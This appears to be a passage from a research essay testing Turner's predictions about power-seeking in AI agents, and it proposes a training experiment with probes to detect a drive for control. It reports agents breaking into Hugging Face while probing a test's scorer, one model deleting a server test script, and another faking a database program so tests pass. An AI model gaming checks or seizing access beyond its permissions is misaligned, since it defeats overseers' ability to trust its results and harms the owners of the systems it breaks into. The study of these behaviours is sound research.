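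In two other cases, models scored higher on influence in ways that did not help with their tasks. An agent based on Qwen2.5-32B was supposed to use a copy of Reddit, but in 40% of its runs it went to real websites. This gave it more places to go and a higher influence score without helping with its task. That is a kind of useless control, though the most likely explanation is that the model knew Reddit's usual address and typed it. In a customer-service test, small models invented invalid commands and received a different error message for each, which the measure counted as influence. Neither result shows that a model preferred having more options. Showing that would require offering a model a choice between two equally useful situations, one with more options than the other.

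### Interest in the score

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Breaking into someone else's computers is a way of gaining control, so the agents' motive matters. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation that the evaluation group METR conducted with Redwood Research. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

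This fits reward-seeking, the rival motive that o3 showed signs of, better than it fits a liking for control. The agents took control as a means to learning about their scores. The finding is somewhat uncertain because 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

Azarm and colleagues saw a milder version of the same behavior. After 15 turns of trying to set up a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the script that tested the server. GPT-5 mini, unable to build a database program, wrote a fake one that returned the answers the tests checked for. Both models used their full access to the computer to pass the tests.

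### Turner's two predictions

Turner's 2024 predictions cover systems built up to 2027, so the period they cover is nearly over. His prediction that agents would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals remains untested. Gemini 2.5 Pro sought power in every run when Azarm and colleagues told it to, but they did not steer it towards another goal for comparison.

He also predicted that agents would seek power in unfamiliar situations, but without a larger plan. He has been right so far about the lack of a plan, since Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only scattered shortcuts and no sign of coherent planning against users' intentions. His prediction about seeking power has held up less well. Models do take power that nobody offered them, but rarely, and nearly always where it helps them finish a task. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether an office task is unlike what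 a model was trained on.

The prediction has partly come true, but agents whose only goal was to finish a stuck task would have fulfilled it just as well. A prediction that agents take power even when it is useless would have been a better test of Turner's theory, and in the closest experiment so far, agents did so once in 210 runs. That result is evidence against a strong drive for control in those ten models, but only weak evidence against Turner's mechanism, because nobody outside the developers knows how often taking control led to reward during the models' training.

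### An experiment that could decide the matter

Researchers could learn more by controlling that training. They might train several copies of one pretrained model by reinforcement learning on long computer tasks. Extra access would never raise the score for one copy, while for the others it would raise the score in 50%, 80%, 90% or 100% of tasks, depending on the copy, and lower it slightly in the rest.

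If the gains, losses and reasoning effort are the same as in the first example of the earlier algebra, a blanket liking for access becomes the better policy once access helps in more than about 87% of tasks. The copies at 90% and 100% should therefore acquire the liking, and the copy at 80% should not. The result at 90% would be the most informative, because at 100% training never penalizes the liking, so it could survive by default, as the liking for keys did.

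A second set of copies could train under a tight limit on the length of their reasoning. If the limit raised the points lost by working things out from 0.2 to 1, the threshold would fall to about 73%, and the copy at 80% should acquire the liking too. If the limit made no difference, saving reasoning is very unlikely to be the reason the means becomes an end.

Some copies should learn to rely on a narrow tool instead of access, such as a particular checklist that helps equally often. If the models trained on access start seeking many forms of control, but those trained on the checklist don't start seeking other kinds of paperwork, the tendency to seek control has spread further than an ordinary habit would. Trying to steer both groups would also provide the comparison that Turner's untested prediction lacks.

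After training, the researchers would offer every copy some control that it can't use. They might leave it an administrator's password after the last task, or let it keep a server if it gives up a few points of its score. They should also offer control unlike anything in training, such as the signals of a model railway or a vote on a committee whose decisions don't affect the model's work. By varying the number of points required, they could measure how many each copy will give up and so detect even a weak liking for control.

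The results would depend heavily on how these offers of extra control were designed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues based their tasks on principles that Kroiz and colleagues published in 2026 for studying models' motives. Under these principles, the user's intention should be clear, the situation should be realistic and the wording should not nudge the model towards the behaviour being studied. The shutdown experiments suggest that the instructions should also neither allow nor forbid the extra control, because a clear order would hide a weak preference and a vague one would leave the model to guess what the user wants.

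A reward-seeker could still confuse the results of a test after being told that nobody is scoring it. Kokotajlo points out that a model might aim to do whatever training would have reinforced, whether or not training is still going on, so it might take a useless password because taking passwords used to score well. Testers could get around this with invented documents like those that Højmark and colleagues gave to o3. One copy of the model would read that graders reward restraint, and another that they reward taking access. The copies are following the grader if they then behave differently, but not if both still give something up for the password.

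Behaviour alone might not show whether a model has a single drive or a large collection of habits, so the last step is to look inside the network. Researchers could train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to recognise offers of server access that would increase the model's control, then check whether the same probe recognises offers of control over budgets, votes and railway signals.

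A probe that detected what different forms of control have in common would not prove that a language model has a drive for control, since the model probably represents this whether or not it has such a drive. A high internal value estimate can also be a misleading sign of what a system pursues. The CoinRun agent had one network that estimated value and another that chose actions. The value estimate was highest beside the wall where the coin usually stood, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent walked through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

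The researchers would therefore have to change the representation and observe the model's behavior. If weakening it makes the model stop taking all kinds of useless control, while it still takes access when a task requires it, then the model has something like a drive, separate from its ability to plan. If the change affects only server access, the model has a habit. If the model stops taking access even when a task requires it, the change has probably damaged its concept of control, and the result reveals little about whether it has a drive.

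The copy that never gained from access is the baseline. If it gives up points for a useless vote, its preference for control probably came from human text, and reinforcement learning is not needed to explain it. If the copies at 90% and 100% give up more points than the baseline for unfamiliar kinds of control, and weakening one shared representation removes the difference, then training has turned control into an end. If they give up no more than the baseline, Turner's argument is much weaker, at least for models of that size and training of that length.
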